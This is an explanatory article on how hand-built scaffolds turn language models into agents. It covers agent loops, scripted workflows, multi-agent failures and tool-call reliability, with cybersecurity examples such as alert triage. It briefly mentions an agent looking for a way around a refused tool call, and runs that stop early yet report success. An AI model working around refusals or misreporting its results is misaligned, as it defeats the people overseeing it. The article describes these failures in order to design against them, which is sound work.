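# Hand-built scaffolding for language model agents: design, reliability and use in cybersecurity

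## What does it take to turn a language model into an agent?

A language model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over several steps. The agent can search files, run commands or query other programs, and each result helps determine the next step. Organisations use such agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and security teams use them to test networks and find bugs. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to do these things. The scaffold is all the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, stores its state and controls when the agent stops. People design most scaffolds by hand, and their choices affect what the agent can do, how it fails and how much harm a failure can cause.

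### From a text function to an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a model as a function from a context c to an output y, written y = LM(c). A single call is a trivial case of an agent, with one answer and no action on the world. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point to two properties of the model that any scaffold has to work around. It is stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next, and stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.

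Suppose a user wants to know which of three servers runs outdated software. A language model on its own can explain how to check but cannot run the check, so any server it names is a guess.

The simplest addition is a set of instructions. The developer writes text that precedes the user's request, saying for example that the agent audits servers, must not change anything on them and should report exact version numbers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each item in the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one of four roles, listed here in decreasing order of weight: system, developer, user and assistant. Instructions change what the model writes, but they don't force it to comply, and the system can still only produce text.

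Tools let a language model act through the text it writes. The developer supplies a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. For example, the default tool in Codex runs a command on the user's machine, and its arguments include the command, the working directory and a time limit. To use a tool, the model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to run a named function with given arguments. The function runs only if the scaffold carries out the request, and the scaffold can also reject it.

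Because the model is stateless, the scaffold also has to supply its memory. It keeps a list of everything so far (instructions, requests, replies and tool results) and sends the whole list with every call. Perrier and Bennett conclude that any apparent continuity belongs to the list. Shortening or rearranging the text can remove earlier decisions. The list also has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

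The system becomes an agent once the procedure runs in a loop, so that the result of one tool call can shape the next, and a rule determines when the loop stops.

### The loop, traced through one task

The whole mechanism fits into a few lines:

```
messages = [developer_instructions, user_task]
repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
    reply = model(messages, tool_descriptions)
    add reply to messages
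    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply                   # the model ends the run
    for each call in reply:
        if permitted(call): result = run(call)
        else:               result = "not permitted"
        add result to messages
return "step limit reached"            # the scaffold ends the run
```

Some working agents are hardly longer. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven agents, nearly all built for programming. The smallest, a research system called mini-SWE-agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the command line.

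For the server question, the loop has two tools. One returns the version of the web server software on a named machine, with an adjustable time limit, and the other reads files from the company's policy folder. On the first call, the model receives two messages, the instructions and the task, and replies with three tool calls, one per machine. The scaffold checks and runs each call, then adds the results. The first server runs version 2.6, the second doesn't respond, and the third runs version 2.7. With the model's reply and these three results added, the second call contains six messages. The model asks to try the second server again with a longer time limit and to read the file that lists the oldest version the company still supports. The second server runs version 2.3, and the oldest supported version is 2.6. On the third call, which contains nine messages, the model writes an ordinary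 reply that names the second server. The run ends because the reply contains no tool call.

The run produced ten messages, but the scaffold sent seventeen, because each call repeats everything before it. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total amount sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin acknowledges that this happens in Codex, which adds new text only at the end so that the model's provider can reuse its earlier computation on the unchanged beginning. The computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation.

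The model decided on its own to retry the second server and look for the policy file, and it decided when to answer. In a scripted flow, developers fix the order of model calls and tool calls in advance, so they would have had to foresee the missing response and write a branch for it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has a loop in which the model makes these choices.

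The developer had already limited what the agent could do by giving it only two tools, neither of which could alter a server. The user chose the task and, in many products, also approves individual actions. In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) proposes a validation step between the model's proposal and its execution, with stricter checks when the stakes are higher. A read-only query can run with little checking, while a payment or a software deployment may need a person's consent. In a commercial product, the model's provider also has some control. For Codex, OpenAI's server sets the system message and the order of the first parts of the prompt.

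Developers disagree most visibly about the last line of the loop, which limits the number of turns. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has a default limit of 100 turns, and Hermes, from the company Nous Research, allows 90 iterations. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, has no cap and runs until the model stops requesting tools. That earlier exit depends entirely on the model's output, so the loop can end too soon. If the model had answered after its first call, before the second server responded, the loop would still have ended. Hermes guards against one version of this by making the model continue if it has edited code and offers a final answer without fresh evidence that the code works.

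### The parts of a scaffold and their names

There is no agreed list of parts. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose eight, and keep a part separate only if it recurs across systems, can fail on its own and plausibly changes what the agent does or costs. Applied to the server check, their division looks like this:

| Part | In the server check | Who settles it |
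|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Query three machines, retry one, then answer | The model, within the developer's limits |
| Context and memory | The message list that accompanies every call | The developer |
| Tool interfaces | The version check and the file reader | The developer; users can often add tools |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions, such as to report exact versions | The developer and the user |
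| Sandbox | Network access to these three machines only | The developer or the user's organisation |
| Permissions | Reading runs automatically; a restart would need consent | The developer writes the rule, the user consents |
| Verification and records | A check of the answer against the results; a log of all calls | The developer |
| Runtime management | Time limits, saved progress, recovery from lost connections | The developer |

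A sandbox is an environment that technically restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxes from permissions because each can fail while the other holds. If the developer had added a tool that restarts servers but forgotten to require consent for it, the agent could take down a working server without leaving its sandbox. Conversely, an approval rule would not stop a process that had already escaped the sandbox. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they treat its relevance to other kinds of work as a hypothesis.

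*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a shorter list of four elements, which it argues are necessary and together sufficient. Macedo tests each by removing it. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can neither observe nor change anything outside its context window. Without control mechanisms, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. The fourth element, active management of what enters and leaves the context, is harder to accept as necessary. Mini-SWE-agent lets its message list grow without bound, so on a strict reading it lacks this element, yet Barbaste and colleagues treat it as proof of how small a complete system can be. Context management looks more like a requirement for long runs than a condition for being an agent.

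The terminology is also unsettled. Much of the 2026 literature prefers "harness" to "scaffold", and some of it uses the words interchangeably. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a policy framework from the United Nations University, explains the harness as a "surrounding scaffold". Reid and colleagues separate the two. Their harness runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, while their scaffold adds tools, memory and planning modules, some of which are meant to improve the model's performance. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also assigns the loop to the harness, but uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions. Where Barbaste and colleagues distinguish the words, they put the loop in the scaffold and reserve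 "harness" for the finished product.

Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction, on the grounds that the running software keeps reassembling whatever the developer prepared beforehand. That seems right for most purposes, and "scaffold" in the wide sense covers both. The line that Reid and colleagues draw is still useful, because something must always execute the tool calls, however good the model is, whereas a module that compensates for weak planning may become unnecessary when a better model arrives. In an older, unrelated sense, a test or evaluation harness is the software that runs a system on set tasks and grades it.

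### How agents reached their present form

Systems that observe and act in a loop are much older than language models. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave this loop the form that language model agents still use. They prompted an existing Google model, PaLM-540B, with a few hand-written examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. They expanded the set of available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a thought, which doesn't change the environment but is added to the context for the next step. For factual questions, the actions in A were searching Wikipedia, looking up a string on a page and finishing with an answer.

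The results were mixed. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the method scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for acting without written thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several articles, it scored 27.4%, below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. It did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where it beat systems trained on many examples by 34 percentage points. The model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action, a now-familiar defect.

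*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for such gains. In its experiments, models succeeded because the examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, not because the models alternated thoughts with actions. Even using synonyms in the examples could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of why models plan better, but it weakens the case for ReAct as a control structure less, because a model that needs outside information must have some way to request and receive it. Model developers have since made worked examples less important by training models directly on multi-step tasks with tools.

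Libraries for linking model calls appeared in the same months. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Harrison Chase (2025) recalls publishing the first LangChain code in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and says it became a default way to build applications on language models. According to the company, early LangChain offered connections to three models and ready-made chains that a developer could start with five lines of code. This spared developers from writing much of the code needed to combine several calls into a system.

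AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, let the model make far more of the decisions. A user gave it a role and up to five goals. The program then used GPT-4 to split the goals into smaller tasks and tried to complete them by browsing the web and working with files, without needing a new command at each step. It attracted enormous interest but worked poorly. Users saw it repeat the same sub-task, lose track of what it had done and run up charges for model calls.

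Early scaffolds were fragile partly because they had to search the model's prose for commands, and a small formatting error could make the run fail. Native tool calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, removed much of this guesswork by returning the tool call as a separate structured object. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe this as a change from free-form suggestions to calls that a machine can execute. The arguments may still be wrong, but the scaffold can check their format before running the call.

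Developers still had to write a separate connector for each outside service. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives tools and data sources a common interface, so that one connector can serve many agents. By July 2026, eight of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied supported it. The protocol also means that developers no longer control an agent's whole tool list, which affects safety. Codex users can attach outside tools through the protocol, but Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so the attached tools have to enforce their own limits.

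With the general coding agents of 2025 and 2026, the scaffold became a finished product. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI have the same basic design. Each combines a general loop, access to a command line, tools for editing files, and text files in which users write standing instructions. Because a command line can start almost any program, an agent built for programming can also query a server or scan a network, and general products now compete with purpose-built agents well outside software development. Barbaste and colleagues counted over two dozen further coding agents in active development. They also found that the developers of all eleven systems they studied had written their own loops instead of using a general-purpose library such as LangChain.

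### Four terms from security work

Checking three servers for old software is a routine security job, and agents now take on much larger ones. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which a participant recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. A cyber reasoning system finds software vulnerabilities, proves they exist and writes patches without human help.

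These jobs differ in what can serve as the loop's stopping rule. In a capture-the-flag task, the loop can stop when the agent's answer matches the flag, which one line of code can check. A penetration test has no such check, because a run that finds nothing may mean that the system is secure or that the agent stopped too early.

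## How do developers script an agent's decisions in advance?

In the server check, the model decided to retry an unresponsive machine and to look up the company's policy. A developer who knew the task well could have scripted both decisions in advance. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) calls a scripted flow a workflow and uses "agent" only for an agent loop, in which the model directs its own process.

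Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also suggests trying something simpler first, because a single model call with relevant documents and a few examples is enough for many applications. Developers rarely have to choose between a workflow and an agent for a whole system. They can fix most decisions in code and leave the rest to the model, but each decision they fix in advance requires an assumption about the input.

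### Five patterns and one stream of alerts

A security operations centre receives alerts all day, most of them harmless. Suppose a developer writes a flow to triage them. The flow classifies each alert, looks up the affected machine in the company's inventory, scores the severity, then closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

```
category   = model("Choose one: phishing, malware, login", alert)
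importance = inventory.get(alert.machine, default=2)     # 1 to 5
threat     = model(QUESTIONS[category], alert)           # 1 to 5
if threat * importance >= 10: escalate(alert)
else:                         close(alert)
```

In this flow, the model answers two questions, while code controls the order of the steps, the arithmetic and the threshold. Anthropic's guide describes five patterns for building such flows, and this example contains two of them.

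The whole sequence is an example of prompt chaining, in which each model call works on the output of an earlier step. The developer can add checks between steps, such as one that rejects any category that isn't on the list. Chaining takes longer than a single call, but each call has an easier task and is more likely to get it right. The developer assumes that every alert needs the same steps in the same order. An alert about five machines wouldn't fit that assumption, because the flow looks up only one.

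The third line adds routing. The category determines which questions the model answers next, so a phishing alert leads to questions about the sender and the links, and a login alert to questions about the location and the device. The model picks the branch, but only from those the developer has written. Separate prompts help because improving a prompt for one kind of input can make it worse for another. Anthropic makes accurate classification a condition for using this pattern. Routing also assumes that the categories cover every input that will arrive, which is easier to overlook.

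With parallel calls, code sends several requests at once and combines the answers. One version divides the work, so that one call reads a suspicious email while another examines its attachment. This assumes that the parts are independent. If the email contains the password for the attachment, a call given only the attachment can't open it. The other version puts the same question to the model several times and takes a vote. If each of three calls misclassifies 10% of alerts and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of alerts. But identical calls to one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller. Anthropic's example, a review of code for vulnerabilities, uses several different prompts, which should make the errors less alike.

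Developers give up more control when they use an orchestrator with workers. A central model reads the alert, chooses the subtasks, assigns them to other model calls and combines their reports. For a stolen password, it might have one worker search the sign-in records and another look for new forwarding rules in the victim's mailbox. Code still fixes the split between orchestrator and workers, but the orchestrator chooses the number and content of the subtasks. Anthropic recommends this pattern for jobs such as changing a large program, where the number of files to edit depends on the request. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the company's Research feature, which also divides its work among several Claude agents. The pattern assumes that the orchestrator can divide the job correctly and that each worker can finish its piece using only the instructions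 it receives.

The fifth pattern pairs an evaluator with an optimiser. One model call writes a draft, a second criticises it, and code passes the criticism back for another attempt. In the triage flow, the draft could be the summary that goes to the analyst, and the evaluator could check each statement against the log. Code fixes the order of the calls, while the evaluator's verdict usually determines the number of rounds. This works only if the criteria are clear and the evaluator can recognise a fault. Anthropic suggests that the pattern fits well when a person's comments would demonstrably improve the draft and a model can supply similar comments.

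### An alert that fits no category

Suppose the company's backup service now reports that an administrator's account has switched off backups of the payroll database. Attackers often do this before they encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom, so an analyst should see the alert. The alert isn't about phishing, malware or a login, but the prompt requires the model to choose one of the three. The model answers "login" because the alert names an account, and the check on the category passes because "login" is on the list.

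The next step looks for the backup service in an inventory of machines and doesn't find it. The code therefore uses the default importance of 2, although the payroll database should have a 5. Then the model answers the questions for login alerts. The administrator's account was active at the usual office, on a known laptop, with no failed login attempts, so the threat score is 1. The product of the two scores is 2, below the threshold of 10, so the flow closes the alert.

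With the right threat score (4) and the right importance (5), the product would have been 20. If only one of the two values had been corrected, the flow would still have closed the alert, because the right importance with the wrong category gives 1 × 5 = 5, and the right threat score with the default importance gives 4 × 2 = 8. Every step ran without crashing and returned a valid value. The flow recorded a low-risk login on an unimportant machine, so an auditor would have to reread the original alert to notice the mistake. Longer flows have more places for such an error to start, and errors compound from step to step.

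The obvious fix is to add a fourth category, "none of these", that sends the alert straight to an analyst, and a rule that escalates any alert about an unknown asset. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, likewise recommend that defensive agents handle routine cases and pass ambiguous or high-impact ones to people. The fix takes up analysts' time and works only if the model chooses the new category. An agent loop might have avoided the problem by querying the backup service directly, but it might also have closed the alert after a superficial look.

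Developers can easily mishandle inputs that fit none of the classes they planned for. OpenAI's *Node reference*, the documentation for a tool that builds scripted workflows, gives the example of a homework helper that sends a question to one of two agents according to its class and ends the workflow if it belongs to neither. This is harmless in a homework helper because the student can ask again, but in a security operations centre the same design would drop an alert without telling anyone.

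### Drawing the flow as a graph

Flows like this one are easy to draw, and several companies have sold tools that turn the drawing into a working program. In Microsoft's prompt flow, each box in the diagram, or node, is a tool such as a model call, a prompt template or a piece of Python. The connections carry the output of one node to the input of the next. Microsoft describes the result as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every connection has a direction and no path leads back to where it started. The triage flow fits this form well, but the back-and-forth between an evaluator and an optimiser can't be represented as a cycle in the graph.

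OpenAI launched a similar tool, Agent Builder, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) shows a customer service flow that begins with a check for attempts to talk the model out of its rules. A classifier and an if/else node then send the customer to one of three agents, for returns, retention or information. The flow ends with a check for invented facts. Agent Builder also has a node that repeats steps while a condition holds, and one that waits for a person's approval. In the triage flow, an approval node could go just before the step that closes an alert.

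The canvas is attractive because people who don't write code can see and discuss the logic. Ramp, a customer that OpenAI quotes, credits it with keeping product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page" and with reducing months of work to a couple of hours. This testimonial comes from a launch announcement, so it isn't strong evidence.

Both companies have since decided to retire these tools. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Agent Builder would close on 30 November 2026, less than fourteen months after its launch, and the company's list of deprecations still gave that date in mid-November. Microsoft will retire prompt flow on 20 April 2027 and no longer recommends it for new projects. Satsangi (2026), in *Prompt flow is being retired*, promised security fixes until then. According to Microsoft's current documentation, however, the container images (the packaged software on which deployed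 flows run) no longer receive security updates. Anyone still running such a flow has good reason to move well before the deadline.

Scripted flows have outlasted the drawing tools. Microsoft directs customers to its Agent Framework, in which developers write the same graph as code. Each node becomes a class, and each conditional node becomes a connection with a condition attached. The framework has no visual editor, and Satsangi warns that some flows will need a redesign. The framework checks the graph for mismatched data types and unreachable steps before running it, but neither check would reveal a kind of alert that nobody had anticipated. OpenAI offers two replacements, a code library for workflows and, for jobs better suited to plain-language instructions, agents inside ChatGPT.

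Many developers were already writing their own code. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Seventeen had built their own implementations instead of using an outside framework. These teams needed to connect the agents to internal systems, found the core loop simple enough to write themselves, or had security policies that ruled out certain libraries.

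### Scripting several agents at once

OpenAI promoted Agent Builder for multi-agent workflows, in which several model instances with different instructions pass work to one another. The developer scripts the roles and handovers as well as the steps. For example, one instance may act as a programmer, another as a tester and a third as a manager. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why such teams often do barely better than a single agent on popular benchmarks.

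Six experts read 150 traces, the full records of individual runs, and listed the types of failure they saw. They refined the definitions until independent readers mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then used the list to annotate more traces, and the final collection has 1,642 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

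The list has 14 types of failure in three categories. Problems of system design account for a little over two fifths of the failures. In these, an agent ignores a requirement of the task, repeats a step it has already finished, or doesn't recognise when to stop. Roughly a third are misalignments between agents, as when one withholds information that another needs or guesses instead of asking for clarification. The rest are problems with verification, in which the system stops too early or approves its work after a poor check or no check.

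The backup alert could easily fail in the second way if a separate agent handled each step. The classifying agent might note that the alert concerned backups but pass on only the word "login", and the scoring agent could not recover the missing detail.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. With the same model, rewriting the role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and reorganising how the agents pass work along raised it by 15.6 points. This is good evidence that the scripting caused some of the failures, though it doesn't establish that a single agent would have avoided them. Most of the traces also come from models of the GPT-4o generation, now far behind the best, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The categories may stay useful for longer, since even a very capable model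 can't use information that another agent never passed on.

### Two jobs that went back to ordinary code

Will Larson, an engineering leader at the financial technology company Imprint, has described two agents that failed at decisions requiring no judgement. The first, in *Building an internal agent*, handled a chat channel where colleagues post pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. People often forgot to mark a post after someone merged the change into the main code. Larson told the agent to read the last ten messages, find those with exactly one link to a pull request, check its status on GitHub, which hosts the code, and mark the post if the request was merged or closed.

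The agent usually did this well, but it sometimes marked unmerged changes, and then nobody reviewed them. A false mark can leave a change waiting indefinitely, which is worse than a colleague briefly looking at a change because its mark is missing. Even occasional false marks defeated the purpose, because readers could no longer trust any of the marks.

Larson's team extended its scaffold so that a Python script could take over from the model, with access to the same tools. GitHub supplies a pull request's status as a fixed value, so a script that checks whether it is "merged" gets the same answer every time. The script can still call a model where that helps. Engineers review the script like any other code before using it.

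The second agent in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* (2026) did a simple version of alert triage. It received messages from Dependabot, a GitHub service that reports known vulnerabilities in the outside software a project uses, and was supposed to notify teams about only the critical ones. After Larson switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the agent became good at using ownership files and recent changes to work out who was responsible for the affected code, which looks like the harder half of the job. But it kept including high-severity alerts and occasionally medium-severity ones, even after Larson repeatedly rewrote the prompt and added many sentences beginning "CRITICAL: you must".

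Dependabot's messages already included the severity. In the new design, a script reads it and discards every issue below the cut-off before any model runs. The script groups the remaining issues by repository, one agent finds the likely owners, and another writes the chat message. Larson had considered keeping the old design and adding an evaluator to catch wrong alerts. He expected this to work but found it unsatisfying, and moved the decision from the model to the script instead.

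Larson reports that the new version works 100% of the time. This is one company's experience, and he gives no count of runs. The figure can't mean that the agent always names the right owner, since he describes that step as finding the most likely one. For the severity filter, the claim is plausible even without statistics. The model had to follow an instruction anew with each message and sometimes didn't, while the script compares two values and can go wrong only if the developer wrote the comparison badly or Dependabot supplied the wrong severity. This advantage didn't extend to the backup alert, where the developer had to anticipate the right category before code could use it.

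Larson now starts with an agent to learn what is difficult about a job, then moves decisions into code one at a time until the model handles only the ambiguous parts. A coding agent can usually turn the old prompt into a script within minutes. He has no general objection to letting agents work freely. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (Larson, 2026), he reports merging 170 pull requests in his busiest seven days, all written by agents. The agents have to verify their changes, and people still approve them. The agent that marked messages had no such check before its decisions reached the reader.

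### Why most deployed systems are scripted

Scripting makes costs easier to plan. The triage flow makes exactly two model calls per alert, so 10,000 alerts a day mean 20,000 calls. An agent loop might need three calls for one alert and thirty for the next. Each call in the loop also sends a longer history than the last, while a call in the triage flow contains only what the developer put in it. Anthropic lists higher costs among the drawbacks of agents.

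A flow is also easier to test. The one above has three categories and two outcomes, so a developer can try all six paths in an afternoon. The developer can also test the classifier separately on a few hundred old alerts whose correct category is known. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, possible sequences, even before counting different arguments. Most of those would never occur, but nobody can list beforehand the ones that will. When a flow goes wrong, the developer can check each intermediate value to find the line responsible. Although a flow's route is predictable, its result can still vary because the model calls inside it can vary from run to run.

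These advantages seem to matter a great deal to people who deploy agents. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 used predefined workflows. One workflow automates getting an insurer's approval for medical treatment. It always looks up coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order, and the agent chooses only how to complete each step. Other pipelines have more than twenty subtasks. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five.

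The teams said they limited their agents' freedom on purpose, to keep the systems controllable and to let experts check the work. Only one of the 20 let its agents explore without a fixed path, and only in sandboxes, with rigorous automated checks on the results. The study recorded what developers chose and didn't compare scripted and unscripted versions of the same system. Its respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks. The data are from April to November 2025, several generations of models ago, and more teams may have loosened their scripts since.

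## What must the code around the model get right at each step?

Each step depends on code that turns the model's text into an action and the outcome back into text, whether a developer scripts the steps or the model chooses them. That code can fail in its own ways. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions the code has to make. Each entry gives an invariant (a condition that should hold in every run), the cases that tend to break it and a way to test it. The list comes mainly from Joshi's experience building Crewroom, a desktop scaffold, and several entries apply older lessons about databases and networks to agents.

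In the earlier server check, the second machine turned out to run version 2.3, while the company supports nothing older than 2.6. Suppose the user now asks the agent to upgrade that machine, and the developer adds a tool for the job. The scaffold puts this description into the prompt:

```
name:        upgrade_server
description: Installs the given version of the web server software
             on one machine, then restarts it. Can take ten minutes.
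arguments:   host     full machine name, required
             version  for example "2.7", required
```

The model replies with a tool call:

```
{"id": "call_8", "name": "upgrade_server",
 "arguments": {"host": "web2.example.com", "version": "2.7"}}
```

### From a description to a valid call

If the description left out the restart, the model might run the upgrade in the middle of the working day. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied only the text supplied to it, from vague to carefully structured. Better tool descriptions predicted better tool use, and consistent instructions predicted better instruction following. The direction of these results is believable, but Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software did the scoring.

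The prompt can easily contradict itself because the scaffold assembles it from separate parts. One part may describe commands as sandboxed while another states that there is no sandbox, and the model then treats the error "operation not permitted" as a sign that the machine is broken. Joshi's rule is that every factual claim in the prompt must be true for the session that receives it. Crewroom broke this rule because its prompt included instructions to use two tools that weren't in the tool list. Both tools could be loaded on demand, but Joshi didn't check whether the model could load them.

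The model's reply arrives in fragments. The provider normally ends it with a stop reason, a code that shows whether the model finished, requested a tool or reached a length limit. If the connection drops just before the upgrade call, the scaffold finds no tool call and treats the opening sentence as a final answer. The run then stops early and reports success. Crewroom had this fault. It stored a stream without a stop reason as a complete answer and exited with the code for success. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds, provider stream errors cut off turns in 25 of one model's 62 runs on one scaffold.

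Joshi recommends that the scaffold either withdraw a reply that was cut off or keep it, mark it as partial and ask the model to continue. If the cutoff falls inside a tool call, Crewroom resends the request up to three times, allowing a longer answer.

A complete reply can still contain malformed arguments, so the scaffold checks that the text parses, the tool exists, and every required argument is present and has the right type. If the version is missing, the scaffold should report to the model that nothing ran, why, and how to resend the call. Repairing the call automatically saves a step, but Joshi allows it only when the text has exactly one possible reading. Under that rule, the scaffold can add a missing bracket but can't guess a version. Validation won't catch a call that names the third server by mistake, because the call is well formed.

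### Running the call once

Next, the scaffold checks whether the call may run, sometimes by asking a person, and starts the tool. The upgrade takes up to ten minutes, and the scaffold could crash during that time, after the new version is in place but before the result arrives. If it repeats the call on restarting, the server goes down a second time. Repeating a payment call would charge the customer twice. Calls that only read data are safe to repeat, and many scaffolds start them before the model has finished its reply.

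Joshi's rule for preventing repeated side effects is to log such a call before the tool starts and to log each result before showing it. If a crash leaves a call in the log without a result, the scaffold gives the model a substitute result with a warning that the outcome is unknown and needs checking before another attempt. In the example, the model can use the version check for this. Joshi killed Crewroom in the middle of a 30-second command three times, and the model received this warning each time.

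The scaffold must also match each result to the call that produced it, using the call's id. If it matches results by order of arrival and the agent upgrades two servers at once, it will assign the results to the wrong servers when the second upgrade finishes first.

Time limits are harder to implement correctly than they look. Crewroom reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command ran to completion and held up the turn for 45 seconds. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during another command, Crewroom reported it as aborted, but it also ran to completion, in all three trials. A model that receives such a report may well run the same command again.

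Having no time limit is also bad. *Finding the Right Fit* describes the same hang under two scaffolds. One had a time limit on its command line, so the model received an error and recovered, while the other had no limit and the model received nothing. Across ten pairs of runs with the same task and model, the outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold returned a failure in a form the model could use, and less often on whether the model could repair it.

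The scaffold also has to retry requests to the model when the provider is overloaded. Separate layers of code often each retry, and their attempts multiply. In Crewroom, the code that sends requests tried three times in each of the outer loop's six rounds, making 18 requests. The display never counted past the second attempt, because the count restarted each round. It also showed a stop time ten minutes after the start, although Crewroom gave up after little more than four minutes. Joshi's rules require a stated limit on total time and attempts, which Crewroom had, and forbid one layer from retrying what another has already retried.

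Joshi sorts the ways a tool call can end into thirteen classes. For the upgrade, five of them show why a plain "error" isn't enough:

| What happened | What the model should read | Likely mistake otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or a person refused the call | Who refused, and that nothing ran | Looking for a way around the refusal |
| The user pressed Stop before answering an approval request | Nothing ran, and nobody refused | Treating the upgrade as forbidden |
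| The run had used up its budget | Nothing ran; finish with what is there | Sending the call again |
| The tool failed | The tool's own error text | Retrying without fixing the cause |
| The tool finished and printed nothing | The call completed with no output | Taking silence for a failure |

### What comes back to the model

The last row has a more dangerous counterpart, in which the model takes an empty result for success. An empty result can mean that a command worked without printing anything, found nothing or never ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that commands failed to run in Qwen Code, a coding agent, on Windows. The Windows command interpreter ends a command at its first line break, so 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as empty programs. Replacing the empty output with a polite message wouldn't have helped. After the upgrade, the agent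 should read the version and rely on that result.

A log of several thousand lines uses up the context window, but a scaffold that keeps only the beginning may discard the line that shows whether the job succeeded. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* recommends keeping the start and the end and condensing the middle. Joshi prefers to save the full output to a file and give the model a preview with the file's location. This loses nothing, but the model has to make another call if it needs the rest.

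Models often work from shortened output. According to *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), the scaffold OpenHands clipped at least one view of a file in 20,839 of 67,074 recorded runs, or 31%. About half of the clipped views showed files that the agent later edited. These counts don't prove that clipping made the edits worse, since difficult tasks also tend to involve more reading.

### Designing tools that leave less to guess

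*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, uses the term "intent-execution gap" for the mismatch between what a model intends and what the scaffold executes. The term also covers cases where the model misunderstands what the scaffold did.

File-editing tools, for example, often take a piece of old text and a replacement. If the old text occurs in four places and the model needs to change only one, a naive tool changes all four. Amazon Science advises that the tool should reject the edit and request a longer passage that occurs only once. After a successful edit, it should return a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, so that the model can check the change. The tool still needs to reject ambiguous edits, because a diff reveals a bad edit only after it has been made, and repairing it takes more steps and context.

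Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The agent's tools at first accepted relative file paths, which start from the current directory, and the model made mistakes with these paths once the agent had moved out of the project's root directory. Anthropic then required absolute paths, which identify the same file from any directory, and the model used them without mistakes. The change removed the need to keep track of the current directory, which a reminder in the prompt would not have done.

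Anthropic spent more time on that agent's tools than on its overall prompt. It also advises against formats that require bookkeeping, such as a diff whose header must state the number of changed lines before the model has written them.

The same approach could improve the upgrade tool. The tool could require the model to supply a third argument, the currently installed version, and return an error if it doesn't match the version on the machine. A call that named the third server by mistake would then fail, because that server runs 2.7, not 2.3. A repeated call to the second server would also fail, because the first call would have already changed its version.

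### When the scaffold changes a correct call

Good tool design relies on the program receiving what the model wrote. Yang and colleagues tested whether the action that runs is the one the tool call describes. They treat the call as the intent, so a model's own mistakes don't count. A shell command passes through up to five stages on its way to a program, and several of them interpret quotation marks and backslashes. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which means something else.

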